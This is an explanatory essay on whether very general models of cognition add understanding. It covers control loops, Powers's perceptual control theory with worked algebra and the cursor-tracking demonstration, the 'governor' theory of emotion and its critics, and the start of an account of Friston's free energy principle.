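# Do Very General Models of Cognition, Such as a Single Goal-Seeking Control Loop, Add Understanding?

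## What a control loop is and what it means to model a mind as one

Several theories describe the whole of cognition (perceiving, remembering, deciding, acting) with one simple scheme. One of the oldest is the control loop, a system that senses a variable, compares it with a target value and acts to reduce the difference. Engineers build control loops into heating systems, cars and aircraft. Since the 1940s, some mathematicians, physiologists and psychologists have proposed that animals and people work on the same principle. Later theorists have replaced it with other single principles, such as a quantity that the brain minimises or a reward that an agent maximises. Researchers still disagree about whether schemes this general explain anything about minds or only describe them in new words.

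A control loop senses a state, compares it with a wanted state, and acts to close any gap between them. The usual example is a thermostat set to 20 °C, which turns the heating on when the room falls below 20 and off when it is warm again. Hunger can be described in the same way. Some state of the body drifts from where it should be, the person eats, the state recovers and the eating stops. But the hungry person also has to remember that the fridge is empty, work out that the shop shuts at eight, weigh a sandwich now against dinner with a friend at nine, and perhaps walk past the shop because of a diet. A thermostat does none of this, so it is unclear whether modelling the person as a control loop explains their behaviour or only outlines what needs to be explained.

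### The parts and the arithmetic

*A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* (Cziko, 2000) uses a car's cruise control to illustrate the parts of a control loop. The speedometer is the sensor. When the driver presses a button at 65 miles per hour, that speed becomes the reference value, or set point, which is the wanted value of the sensed variable. A comparator subtracts the sensed speed from the reference value to get the error, which is −5 at 70 miles per hour. The effector, here the throttle, then cuts the fuel; if the error were positive, it would add fuel. Hills, headwinds and a heavy trailer are disturbances, outside influences that would change the speed if the loop did not act. Speed is the controlled variable because the loop holds it steady. Fuel is not controlled in this sense, since it has to change with every hill to keep the speed steady.

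A little algebra shows why this works. Let p be the temperature that a thermostat's sensor registers, r the reference value, and o the number of degrees that the heating adds. Let d be the temperature that the room would settle at with the heating off, which covers the weather, draughts and open windows all at once. Then

p = o + d

Suppose that the heating responds in proportion to the error. (Many household thermostats only switch on and off, but the proportional kind is easier to analyse.) The gain, G, is how much action the loop produces for each unit of error:

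o = G(r − p)

The reading depends on the output and the output depends on the reading, so one has to solve the two equations together. Substituting the second into the first gives p = Gr − Gp + d, and collecting the terms in p gives

p = (Gr + d) / (1 + G)

Suppose the dial is set to 20 and the room would be at −10 without heating. With a gain of 1, p = (20 − 10)/2 = 5, because an error of 15 degrees produces only 15 degrees of heating. With a gain of 100, p = (2,000 − 10)/101 = 19.7. The error is now only about 0.3 degrees, but multiplying it by 100 gives the 29.7 degrees of heating needed to keep the room at 19.7.

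If the weather then warms by ten degrees, so that d = 0, the high-gain loop settles at 19.8. The room has warmed by only a tenth of a degree because the heating has dropped by 9.9. Yet the rule for the output doesn't include d. The device has no outdoor thermometer or forecast, and it can't distinguish an open window from a cold front. It offsets both because both change p.

The engineer William Powers worked out a more general version of this algebra that does not require straight-line responses. His perceptual control theory treats behaviour as the control of perceptions by a hierarchy of loops. In his experiments, people moved a stick to control a bar of light on a screen. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978), Powers estimated that their gain was typically 30 or more, so only about 3 per cent of a disturbance's effect remained.

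The same algebra limits what behaviour can show about a mind. Solved for the output, the equations give o = G(r − d)/(1 + G), which approaches r − d as G grows, so a large gain barely affects the output. A gain of 100 produces 29.7 degrees of heating and a gain of 1,000 produces 29.97. A plot of heating against weather over a whole winter would show a very regular line, but that line would mostly describe the house. Powers gives the example of a bird, its eyes fixed in its head, that turns its head to follow a bug. The head has to turn exactly as far as the bug moves to keep the image in place on the retina, so the bird's nervous system could be crude and variable and still produce the same regular data. Powers's equations apply widely because they assume no model of the organism's inside, and for the same reason a good fit to them leaves almost entirely open how the organism works inside.

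High gain can make a loop unstable, which the steady-state algebra doesn't show because it leaves out time. Suppose the heating works in steps and jumps at each step to the full output that the rule prescribes. At −10 degrees the error is 30, so with a gain of 100 the rule prescribes 3,000 degrees of heating. The next reading is 2,990, and the rule prescribes 297,000 degrees of cooling. Powers prevents this by letting the output move only a fraction of the way at each step. With a fraction of 1/(1 + G), here 1/101, the loop reaches 29.7 degrees of heating in one step. Above 2/(1 + G), the swings grow without limit. Engineers therefore tune a loop's timing as well as its strength, and they often add two terms to the rule. According to FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the companion to a textbook on feedback, a term for the accumulated error removes the leftover 0.3 degrees, which proportional action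 alone never does, and a term for the error's rate of change adjusts the output for where the error is heading.

### How the loop became a model of mind

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, that work led to a short essay they wrote with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. Scientists at the time distrusted the word "purpose" because it seemed to require that a future state cause a present action. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) defined it mechanically. In their strict sense, behaviour is purposeful when it is controlled by the margin of error between the present state and a goal. A clock doesn't qualify because its orderly motion isn't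 directed toward a final state. A torpedo that steers by signals from its target does have a built-in purpose, and it is guided by those signals rather than by a future event.

They applied the definition to people as well. Someone who lifts a glass of water chooses to drink but doesn't choose which muscles to contract, and the movement corrects itself on the way. In patients with disease of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills. A machine that overcorrects swings in the same way. Because of this similarity, they suggested that the cerebellum's main job is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. This did more than redescribe a symptom physicians already knew, because it linked the symptom to a particular kind of fault in a particular organ, but it wasn't a prediction.

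Rosenblueth and colleagues claimed only a limited likeness between machines and organisms. They compared what enters and leaves each system, setting its structure aside, and on that basis placed machines and organisms in the same broad classes. They wrote that the inner workings differ deeply. An eye takes in a scene through millions of receptors at once, while the television of their day scanned it point by point at enormous speed. Of a complete model, they remarked that "the ultimate model of a cat is of course another cat". Some goal-directed acts also don't fit the control-loop model. A snake's strike, for example, is probably over before any signal from the frog could correct it.

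Wiener named the new field cybernetics and defined it as the study of control and communication in animals and machines. According to *On the history of Ludwig von Bertalanffy's "General Systemology"*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby called cybernetics a theory of machines that deals with how they behave rather than what they are.

The revolution in psychology that control theory's supporters expected did not happen. Cziko blames, among other things, the digital computer, which suited theories of symbols and logic better than theories of continuous signals. Powers puts part of the blame on a diagram. Wiener had drawn the reference value as an arrow entering the loop from outside and labelled it "input", as engineers do, and psychologists took the input for a stimulus. In an organism, the senses feed the loop at a different point, and nobody outside sets the reference value. A cruise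 control has buttons for setting the speed, but a driver has no such buttons. She may see the speed limit drop and slow down or, in Cziko's example, speed up to annoy her passenger. The loop explains how she holds a speed, but not why she wants that speed. Similarly, much of what we would want to explain about the hungry person with a diet and a dinner date is the reference value.

Psychologists also arrived at the control loop by trying to explain how knowledge leads to action. Edward Tolman had argued that a rat in a maze carries something like a map of it in its head. His critic Edwin Guthrie objected that this left the rat "buried in thought", since nothing in the theory explained why it would move. In *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, Miller, Galanter and Pribram (1960) sided with Tolman but conceded in their opening chapter, *Images and Plans*, that a hungry rat's knowledge of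 where the food is does not by itself explain why it goes there. To connect knowledge to action, they proposed a cycle of test, operate, test and exit, in which an organism checks whether a condition holds, acts if it does not, checks again, and stops once it does. Xiong and Proctor (2018), in *Information Processing*, quote the "cybernetic hypothesis" behind this proposal, which holds that the feedback loop is the basic building block of the nervous system.

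The opening chapter describes a person who decides to deal with a pile of neglected letters, and the cycle fits well enough. The person checks whether any letters are left, answers one, checks again, and stops when the pile is gone. The cycle explains why the person keeps going and why they stop. But composing a reply to an awkward letter falls under "operate", and the cycle doesn't explain how the person does that until someone breaks it down into smaller cycles. This gap is the basis for the later objection that loops rename the problem.

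Around the same time, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Jeff Shaw built a version of the idea into a working program, the General Problem Solver, which compared the current state of a problem with the goal and chose moves that would narrow the gap. According to Xiong and Proctor, someone had to give the program a representation of each new domain's problem, the possible moves, and information about which moves would bring the goal closer. The method of reducing the difference was general, but much of the intelligence was probably in the information people supplied for each domain.

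### Frameworks, specific models and levels of explanation

The General Problem Solver without a problem is a framework, meaning a general vocabulary or principle that yields predictions only when someone adds specific assumptions. A specific model is a framework with those assumptions filled in, so it predicts particular observations. The statement "A control loop regulates this room" belongs to the framework. It is compatible with a temperature of 19.7 degrees, with 5 degrees if the gain is low, and with 12 degrees if somebody turned the dial down. Adding r = 20, G = 100 and d = −10 gives a specific model that is compatible only with 19.7 degrees.

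Modeling a person as a control loop is hard to test because nobody can directly observe the person's reference value, the state the loop works to reach. Suppose a theorist holds that people eat to close the gap between a sensed state and a wanted one. If a guest keeps eating when full, the theorist can say that her reference value is higher than anyone thought, or that she is controlling the host's good opinion of her. If she fasts, the theorist can say that a stronger loop has overridden hunger. Any of these explanations could be true, but a theorist who can choose among them after seeing what she does hasn't ruled out any behavior.

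Specific models of hunger are still possible. Powers works through one for an animal that earns each food pellet by pressing a lever n times. If the animal controls its rate of feeding at r pellets a minute, it will press n × r times a minute. If the experimenter drops in free pellets at a rate d, pressing should fall to n(r − d) and stop when d reaches r. For example, an animal that settles at 2 pellets a minute when each takes 10 presses is pressing 20 times a minute. If each pellet instead takes 20 presses, it should press 40 times a minute, and if the experimenter then adds one free pellet a minute, it should drop back to 20. One measurement fixes r, and the model then predicts how pressing will change with n and d, so an animal that pressed just as often despite the free food would refute the model. It would not refute the framework, since one could always say that the animal was controlling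 something else. Powers reports that free food does reduce pressing as the model requires. He also grants that such an experiment shows only that the animal acts as a good controller of its food supply. The equations don't explain how it learned that levers produce food.

A model can also be exact about one kind of question and uninformative about another. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the first chapter of his 1982 book on vision, Marr distinguished three levels at which we have to understand any device that processes information: what it does and why, how it does it, and which physical parts carry it out. His example is a supermarket cash register. It adds, because shopping imposes conditions that together define addition: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't affect the bill, paying for the goods in two piles costs the same as paying for them all at once,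 and a refund cancels a purchase. To add, the register might use ordinary decimal numerals and carry from right to left. Its parts might be gears or transistors, and a child with a pencil could follow the same procedure.

Marr held that the three levels constrain one another only loosely, and his own work supports this. He and Tomaso Poggio devised two procedures for matching the images from the two eyes. Both were based on the same theory of what the brain had to compute, so even a correct theory could not show which procedure, if either, the brain used. Experiments on human perception counted against the first and favoured something close to the second.

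"The mind is a control loop" can therefore mean different things. It may mean that people hold certain variables steady against disturbances, which an experimenter can check by disturbing a variable and watching whether they compensate. It may mean that they do this by computing an error and acting on it, rather than by predicting the disturbance and acting beforehand. Or it may mean that identifiable nerve cells carry the reference value and the error. Evidence for the first claim is fairly easy to get but, as the bird and the bug illustrate, lends little support to the other two.

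### The dispute and the main answers to it

Researchers disagree about whether a very general model of cognition adds understanding or is only a compact way of talking. Powers and his followers think it adds understanding, because one can find out which variables a person controls and then closely predict the person's actions. Karl Friston goes further with the free energy principle, which holds that anything that persists acts as if it were minimising a single quantity, an upper bound on how improbable its observations are. Some researchers in artificial intelligence similarly argue that an agent that learns to maximise reward in a rich enough world will acquire its other abilities along the way. Critics reply that all of these schemes label the hard parts of cognition without explaining them. Others would rather build detailed models of the whole mind in which every component has to run.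 A more conditional view is that a general model is informative to the extent that someone has specified it in enough detail for an observation to count against it.

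## The case that behaviour is made of control loops

Writing for computer hobbyists in *The Nature of Robots*, Powers (1979) held that organisms really do work much as control systems work, and added, "I am not talking metaphorically." His argument starts from the fact that people repeatedly get the same result by doing different things. One jar lid is tight and the next is loose, and a glass of beer gets lighter as it empties, yet people still manage to open the jar and sip the beer. A fixed command to the muscles could not produce these results, because the muscles have to do something different each time.

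Powers reasoned that when disturbances are unpredictable, an organism can repeat a result only by sensing that result and acting on the difference between it and some wanted state. A system that does this is by definition a control loop. The argument's weak point is the word "only", because some compensation comes from prediction. For example, someone who sees that a glass is full can brace an arm before lifting it. The argument is strongest for disturbances that nobody could predict, and Powers built his best-known demonstration around one of these.

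His view also answers the question of what counts as a behaviour. Mansell and Carey (2015), in *A perceptual control revolution?*, ask whether opening a door consists of the muscle contractions, the movement of the door or the person's judgement that it is open, and whether it still counts if a gust of wind opens the door. On Powers's account, the person is bringing about the perception of an open door, so they have no need to act if the wind opens it first.

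### Powers's theory step by step

Powers published an outline with two colleagues in 1960 and the full theory in a 1973 book, *Behavior: The Control of Perception*. Each loop has the same parts as the cruise control, but Powers calls the sensor the input function and the effector the output function. The input function turns input from the senses into a perceptual signal for the comparator.

The book's title mentions perception because a loop holds its own perceptual signal steady, and it holds the world steady only to the extent that the signal tracks the world. *The Mind in the Wheel* (Slime Mold Time Mold, 2025), a series by pseudonymous bloggers who have revived this way of thinking, illustrates this with an old thermostat that senses temperature with a metal coil. If the dial is set to 72 °F and someone ties the coil with string so that it always reads 60 °F, the furnace will run until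 it breaks, however hot the house gets.

The actions can vary as long as the perception matches its target. A person in glaring light can narrow their pupils, turn their head, walk into the shade or put on sunglasses. The input function can be simple or very complex. A signal for brightness might come almost straight from the eye, while a signal for "I am winning this match" would take a lot of computation, and the theory doesn't specify how the brain does that computation.

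Higher loops act by setting the reference values of the loops below them, not by moving muscles. In Mansell and Carey's example, a tennis player who wants to win sets lower loops to keep the ball in court and to place it away from the opponent, and those loops set others in turn. Powers expected to find hundreds of loops at a given level in a human being, but no more than 10 or 12 levels. The hierarchy explains where most of a person's reference values come from, but not where the loops at the top get theirs.

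Several higher loops can share the same lower ones. Suppose a waiter carries a tray in both hands. One loop controls the height of his left hand and another the height of his right. Above them, one loop controls the tray's average height and another its tilt. The tray needs to rise 10 centimetres, and its left end is 4 centimetres lower than its right. The height loop adds 10 to both hands' reference values, while the tilt loop adds 2 to the left hand's and subtracts 2 from the right's. The left hand rises 12 centimetres and the right hand 8, which leaves the tray level and 10 centimetres higher on average. Neither higher loop needs information about the other. Powers got the same result in a simulation with three loops at each of two levels, and argued that n higher loops can work independently if the level below has n separate things to adjust.

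If the waiter also wants his left hand at the height of a particular shelf, he has three goals and two hands, and in general he can't meet all three. Mansell and Carey describe a child who wants to stay close to safety and also to explore. Each loop pushes harder as the other moves the child away from its reference value, and neither error goes away. Powers thought unresolved conflicts like this cause the loss of control people feel in psychological distress. He devised the method of levels, a style of therapeutic questioning that directs a client's attention to the higher goals behind the conflict.

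When control keeps failing, according to the theory, a trial-and-error process called reorganisation alters the higher loop until control returns. The child might settle on exploring within sight of a parent. The theory also uses reorganisation to explain how loops become well tuned in the first place. Powers later gave it a specific search procedure, but trial and error is still slow when there are many things to change, and people sometimes learn what they need from a single remark.

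The theory covers planning more briefly. Each loop stores past perceptions, and when there is no chance to act, it can feed one of them back to itself as though it were happening. Mansell and Carey count this as an account of imagery, expectation and planning. When a hungry person works out whether the shop will still be open, the account identifies where in the control system that reasoning might happen, but doesn't describe its steps.

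There is more evidence for the motor end of the hierarchy. A simulated walking robot built from such loops stays upright on uneven ground and in wind it cannot sense. In experiments by the psychologist Richard Marken and his colleagues, people also took longer to control complex perceptions than simple ones, even when both required the same movement. A hierarchy would produce that delay, but almost any theory in which harder judgements take more steps would also predict it.

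### The cursor demonstration

For Powers's demonstration, a person sits at a screen with a handle that moves left and right. The screen shows three cursors, one above another, each drifting from side to side in its own slow pattern. The person picks one and holds it still near the middle for about a minute. For the top and bottom cursors, the computer adds the handle's position, H, to a disturbance, D, that the person can't see, and puts the cursor at the total:

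C = D + H

For the middle cursor, the handle works in reverse. Perfect control at the centre of the screen means C = 0, so H = −D, and the handle must offset the disturbance at every moment.

After a little practice, everyone comes close to doing this. A correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relationship, from 0 for none to 1 or −1 for a perfect match. Powers reported typical correlations, ignoring sign, of 0.995 between the handle and the disturbance and only about 0.1 between the handle and the cursor. The task is easy to repeat with a computer mouse, and one home attempt gave −0.987 between the hand and the disturbance, where about −0.99 is typical. The hand closely follows the disturbance, which the person can't see, and seems almost unrelated to the cursor, the one thing they can see.

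Powers called this a paradox for anyone who thinks stimuli cause behaviour, since the disturbance can reach the person only through the cursor. The explanation is that the person nudges the handle when the cursor strays and stops when it is back, so the handle's position is the running total of those nudges. When the cursor is on its mark, the handle could be anywhere, depending on how the disturbance has changed. The cursor's position is therefore a poor guide to where the hand is, even though it affects where the hand goes next. Powers granted that one might find some statistical relation between the cursor's position and the handle's acceleration.

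The sizes of the two correlations follow from the set-up. Rearranging the equation gives H = C − D. Suppose the cursor still wobbles a tenth as much as the disturbance would have moved it, and the wobble is uncorrelated with the disturbance. The correlation of H with D is then −1/√1.01, or about −0.995, and the correlation of H with C is 0.1/√1.01, or about 0.1. These match Powers's figures, but as with the bird and the bug, any method that kept the cursor equally still would produce the same numbers.

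The case for a loop therefore rests on there being no other way to hold the cursor still. The person can't see the disturbance, so they can't react to it directly. They could perhaps learn a regular pattern from the cursor's past movements and anticipate it. Two of Powers's three disturbances were regular, a smooth wave and a zigzag, but the third was random, and people could hold the cursor still against that one too.

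Powers thought that psychologists had misread their experiments for generations, victims of a "monstrous illusion". If the screen also shows a marker that moves with the disturbance, a practised person can ignore it and do as well as before. But a bystander who compared the records would find that the marker predicts the hand's movements almost perfectly while the cursor hardly predicts them at all, and would conclude that the person is responding to the marker. In his view, psychologists make the same mistake, because what they call stimuli are disturbances to variables that their subjects control. They overlook the controlled variables because a well-controlled variable barely moves.

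The cause of an action can also lie entirely inside the person. Someone who decides to hold the cursor an inch to the left will move the handle even though nothing on the screen has changed. An experimenter who records only stimuli and responses has no way to record that decision. *The Experimental Method is Crippling Psychology*, an essay from the same school, adds that the variables experimenters manipulate and measure both lie outside the organism, and that researchers usually average results over people who may behave quite differently.

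This problem is serious in experiments where people act continuously on something the experimenter is disturbing. It is less serious when someone presses a key in response to a red light, because the key press can't cancel the light. Marken has tried to extend the theory to such tasks by treating people's answers as a way of controlling a perception that a rule has been followed. Mansell and Carey report that Marken's model fitted the data better than a stimulus-response model when he disturbed the cursor that people used to answer. But disturbing the cursor makes the task more like tracking, where one would expect a control-loop model to fit well.

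### Finding out what someone controls

The demonstration also shows how to discover a person's goal without asking, using what control theorists call the test for the controlled variable. The experimenter guesses which variable the person is controlling, works out how far a disturbance would move it if nobody resisted, then applies the disturbance and measures how far the variable actually moves. If it moves as far as expected, the guess was wrong. If it barely moves, and the person's actions account for the difference, the experimenter keeps the guess and looks for a new disturbance that would distinguish the guessed variable from similar ones.

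With three cursors, a computer can easily pick out the chosen one from the records alone. In the calculation above, the chosen cursor's variance (its average squared distance from its mean position) is 1 per cent of the disturbance's. The other two vary in position more than they would if nobody touched the handle, because the handle's movement adds to their own disturbances.

Similar variables are harder to separate. In another tracking task, a person keeps a cursor level with a target that moves up and down some distance to the side. The person might be controlling the vertical gap between the two, or the angle of the line that joins them. Both are zero when the cursor and target are level, so good tracking doesn't show which variable the person controls. Moving the cursor and target further apart sideways helps to distinguish them, because a given gap then makes a smaller angle, and a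 person who controls the angle should track less well. Two people who did the task at five separations got worse as the separation grew. A model that controlled the angle accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in their performance, compared with 51 per cent for a model that controlled the gap.

The gap model could also match the decline if it ignored gaps below a certain size and that size grew with the separation. This took four extra parameters, while the angle model matched the decline without any. However, the angle model tracked far better than either person did until it was adjusted too. The test narrows down what a person controls, but the final choice may depend on which model needs less adjustment.

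Critics have asked whether any of this matters outside tracking tasks. Mansell and Carey answer with Marken's model of a baseball fielder running to catch a high ball. The model fielder controls how far the ball's image strays sideways from a central point on the retina and how fast the image moves. It arrives where the ball comes down without using the physics of flight or predicting the landing place. They also describe research on rats and cockroaches, in which an animal with food dodges another that is trying to steal it. The dodges vary a great deal, and a researcher who catalogued them could easily miss that the distance between the two animals stays above a minimum. Simulated animals that control this distance behave in the same way.

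Jeffrey Vancouver, a psychologist at Ohio University, used the theory to make a less obvious prediction. If people act on their errors, they should do worse when confidence in their ability makes them less attentive to those errors. Mansell and Carey report that raising people's confidence did lower their performance at an analytic game, and that the result has been replicated. This is better evidence than a close fit to tracking data, because most psychologists expected confidence to improve performance. However, the theory predicts this drop only if we also assume that confidence reduces attention to error.

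### One governor for each drive

Slime Mold Time Mold came to control loops from obesity research, as they explained in a podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg, *A new paradigm for psychology research* (Greenberg, 2025). They had been working with the idea that the body maintains a certain weight as a thermostat maintains a temperature, and they began to see similar control loops everywhere. They want psychologists to name the parts of their subject and the rules by which those parts interact. The part they propose is the "governor", a control loop that drives behaviour.

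They propose many governors. The governor for thirst keeps the concentration of the blood within a narrow range. Being too hot and being too cold have separate governors, for a reason they take from Powers, who argued that a neural comparator can register error in only one direction. They also point out that a sick person can feel hot and cold at once. Other governors handle pain, danger, disease and social standing. Hunger may need dozens, since people crave salt and sugar separately and can still want cake after a large dinner. They told Greenberg that the total could be in the hundreds or even the thousands. They think these many loops share a universal design, so "the mind is a control loop" is a misleading summary of their view, as it is of Powers's.

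Powers arranged his control loops in levels. In *The Mind in the Wheel*, the loops, called governors, compete side by side, because a person has many drives and one body. Slime Mold Time Mold suggest that each governor votes for actions that should reduce its error and against actions that should increase it, casting more votes when the error is larger. A "selector" counts the votes, and the leading action goes ahead if it has enough votes and a clear enough margin. Sparrows in a park, for example, hop towards breadcrumbs scattered near a person's feet, then stop at a distance where hunger and fear roughly balance.

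Voting requires a governor to do much more than a thermostat can. People can avoid a hot stove without burning a hand first, so the pain governor must vote against touching it while pain is still at zero. To do that, it has to predict what touching the stove would do. Slime Mold Time Mold accept this, and say that governors use a model of the world to predict their errors. Much of what we would want to know about the mind is then in that model and in the selector, and they say they can't tell exactly how the selector works. They are encouraged by a model of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, that Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney developed in 1999 to solve the same problem of choosing between actions. The two models largely agree, although the bloggers say they designed theirs without considering neuroscience.

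Slime Mold Time Mold treat whatever successful behaviour reduces towards zero as an error signal. Drinking reduces thirst, escape reduces fear, and regaining status reduces shame. They therefore define an emotion as the error signal of a governor that drives behaviour. By this definition, thirst and the need to urinate are emotions, but happiness isn't, because nobody acts to get rid of it.

Happiness is instead what people get from correcting an error, and they get more of it when the correction is large and fast. A hiker who comes in from the February cold to a fire, dry socks and a feast corrects several large errors at once. The happiness then fades. In their illustration it halves each day, so 100 points become 50 and then 25. At that rate, someone who gained h points every day would level off at 2h (the sum of h + h/2 + h/4 and so on), and someone who corrected half as much error would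 end up half as happy. They suggest that this level helps people judge whether their habits are working. A person with plenty of happiness should stick to the restaurants they know, and a person with little should try new ones. In the interview they added that happiness may depend on how far a correction exceeds what the person expected, since a good sandwich eaten every day brings little joy.

Personality, on this view, consists largely of differences in the governors' settings. People can differ in their reference values, in how many votes a governor gets for a given error, in how much drift it allows before it acts, and in its gain. If Alice's sugar governor gets extra votes, she will eat her dessert first but consume no more sugar over a month than other people. If Bob's has a high reference value, he will be in no special hurry to eat dessert but will consume more sugar overall. The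 model therefore distinguishes between people whom a trait label such as "sweet tooth" would group together.

It is much harder to tell which setting is unusual in a real person. Slime Mold Time Mold admit that they can't yet measure a governor's error or its strength, and don't know the units for either. They propose to rank drives by setting them against each other. Their first example is a nutrition study in which 14 men ate pizza on two occasions. The men averaged about 1,500 calories when asked to stop when comfortably full, and more than 3,000 when asked to eat until they couldn't manage another bite. The ratio between the two amounts varied widely from man to man, which might reflect the relative strengths of hunger and satiety. But hunger should have stopped driving the men to eat once they were comfortably full, so Slime Mold Time Mold add another governor, for pleasing the researchers,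 to explain the rest of the pizza. A motive like that is plausible, but the ratio then depends on three unknown strengths instead of two.

Depressed people may eat too much or too little, and sleep too much or hardly at all. Slime Mold Time Mold attribute this to paired governors. One governor makes a person eat enough and another stops them from eating too much, so a fault that interferes with governors can push appetite either way. Loss of interest in sex has no opposite symptom, they suggest, because no governor guards against too much sex. They also expect some depressed people to overheat and others to get too cold. Doctors could check this prediction, which goes beyond the symptoms their theory was meant to explain.

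They think "depression" covers several problems, which have in common only that the person is rarely happy. If the errors are normal but correcting them produces no happiness, the person eats, works and sees friends as usual but feels dead inside. If all error signals shrink by half, a meal that would have corrected 10 points of hunger corrects only 5 and gives half the satisfaction. Waiting until hunger reaches 10 would restore the pleasure of each meal but halve the number of meals. If the errors shrink almost to nothing, the person has hardly any reason to get out of bed. Errors that are twice too large would produce something like mania. People can also be depressed without any fault, if they are so comfortable that they never have a large error to correct.

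Sleep deprivation relieves depression in up to half of cases, usually briefly. Slime Mold Time Mold suggest that extreme tiredness creates an error large enough that correcting it produces noticeable happiness. If so, sleep deprivation should work well for people who are too comfortable and badly for people whose corrections produce no happiness at all. They don't report that anyone has sorted patients into these two groups.

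### Objections to emotions as errors

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about how the brain works, replied to the series in *Re SMTM* (May 2025). He agrees that people have innate drives, that feedback control is real and important, and that personality often reflects the strengths of different drives, but he objects to making feedback control a theory of the whole brain. He writes that the shoulder has a ball-and-socket joint and the kidney filters blood, and that nobody feels the need for a grand theory of the body that unites the two.

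One of Byrnes's objections concerns pleasure. People often enjoy a beautiful view, a joke or a puppy licking their face without having lacked anything beforehand, whereas a hungry person who eats can be described as correcting an error. The only evidence that they were short of views or laughter would be the pleasure that the shortage is supposed to explain. Byrnes prefers to say that pleasure signals that something good is happening now, and that correcting an imbalance is one important case of this. This definition avoids inventing shortages, but it leaves open what makes something good. He would use "happiness" only for a mood, and thinks that Slime Mold Time Mold switch between the mood and the feeling of pleasure.

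He also doubts that comfort leads to depression. As he understands it, an episode often follows something going wrong, such as a death in the family, and he asks for statistics that show otherwise. Slime Mold Time Mold cite the boredom of the idle rich and, as evidence that hardship protects against depression, reports that admissions to psychiatric hospitals fell during the Blitz. Those reports fit their theory, but war changes more than the size of people's errors. For instance, it also gives people company and useful work.

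Byrnes would accept that a governor exists if a hypothesis assigned a particular job to a particular group of brain cells, made sense as an algorithm and as a product of evolution, and held up when experimenters traced or manipulated the cells. He thinks some work on hunger and on loneliness in rodents meets this demanding standard. Experiments on choice alone would not persuade him. For example, Slime Mold Time Mold suggest offering people salt with and without iodine, but Byrnes points out that people short of iodine might prefer the iodised salt because they have learned that its taste goes with feeling better later. The test for the controlled variable is limited in the same way, since it can show that someone keeps a variable steady but not whether the loop responsible is innate or learned.

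Byrnes's most direct challenge to the theory of emotion is his observation that angry people tend to look for more reasons to be angry. If anger were an error signal, they should act in ways that reduce it. He observes that sad people similarly look for reasons to be sad, and anxious people dwell on everything that could go wrong.

Greenberg raised a similar objection with the bloggers that September. He said that two angry people often make each other angrier until they come to blows. The bloggers conceded that anger was among the worst fits for their model and might turn out to be a different kind of signal, but they still leaned towards treating it as the error of a governor that regulates something like social control. They pointed out that anger does eventually go to zero. Greenberg replied that this happens because the threat has gone. The bloggers answered that any governor stops signalling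 when the thing it senses is back within limits.

This isn't enough to make anger an error signal. Many states fade once their cause has gone, but in a control loop the action itself has to reduce the error. Control theory has a better answer to Greenberg's quarrel. When two loops have incompatible reference values for the same variable, each disturbs the other, and both push harder. According to Mansell and Carey, the sociologist Kent McClelland has used control loops in this way to simulate escalating violence between groups. But conflict between loops doesn't explain the anger of someone who lies awake alone, adding to a list of grievances. If anger is an error signal, people who get the chance to act on it should calm down sooner than people who don't. If acting on it mostly makes them angrier, the governor is the wrong model for anger.

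## The case that every mind minimises one quantity

Slime Mold Time Mold don't know what units to use for a governor's error, so they can't yet say how much thirst should outweigh a given amount of fear. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle offers one unit for every drive, which is how improbable a state is for the creature. A fever and a dry throat can then be compared, at least in principle, by how rarely a healthy person has each.

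Friston's argument starts from survival. A fish spends nearly all its time in water and dies if it stays out for long. Organisms that survive stay within a narrow range of states, so they must avoid observations that are improbable for their kind. Friston treats perception, action, learning and even evolution as ways of doing this. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) is written as a conversation, in which Friston reduces the principle to the advice "avoid surprises and you will last longer". The philosophers Jakob Hohwy and Andy Clark have each written a book around the related idea that the brain constantly predicts its own input.

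### Surprise and its upper bound

Surprise here measures how improbable an observation is under an organism's model. If the model gives an observation o the probability p(o), the surprise of o is −ln p(o), where ln is the natural logarithm. An observation that was certain has a surprise of 0, one with even odds has 0.69, and a one-in-a-hundred observation has 4.6. This measure differs from the feeling of surprise. In Clark's example, a person who sees a pink elephant in the room is astonished, yet an elephant may be the interpretation that makes the light reaching their eyes least improbable.

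The organism's model is a generative model, which describes how hidden states of the world, s, produce observations, o. It consists of a prior, p(s), which is the probability of each state before any observation, and a likelihood, p(o|s), which is the probability of each observation given that state. Multiplying them gives p(o, s), the probability of the state and the observation occurring together.

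Suppose an animal assigns a probability of 0.5 to food being behind a rock. In its model, a smell occurs with probability 0.8 if the food is there and 0.2 if it isn't. The animal then detects the smell. In the model, the probability of the smell and food together is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the probability of the smell without food is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Their total, 0.5, is p(o), so the surprise is −ln 0.5 = 0.693. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given evidence, the correct belief in food is now 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

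With two possible states, finding p(o) takes one addition. With 30 separate yes-or-no facts to consider, there are more than a billion combinations to add up. The way round this is to start with some belief, q(s), and give it a score:

F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)]

F is the variational free energy, and E_q means an average over the states, weighted by the belief q. The score depends only on the belief and the model, and the organism has both. If the animal ignores the smell and stays at 0.5, then

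F = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.916

If it moves to 0.8, then

F = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.693

No other belief scores lower, and this score equals the surprise. Complete certainty that the food is there would score −ln 0.4, which is again 0.916, so in this case jumping to a conclusion scores the same as ignoring the evidence.

Rearranging the definition shows why the score works:

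F = KL(q(s) || p(s|o)) − ln p(o)

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the belief q is from the correct belief, p(s|o). It is zero when they match and positive otherwise. For the animal that stayed at 0.5, it is 0.223, the difference between 0.916 and 0.693. The rest of the formula is the surprise, which doesn't depend on q. So any change in q that lowers F brings q closer to the correct belief, and F can never fall below the surprise.

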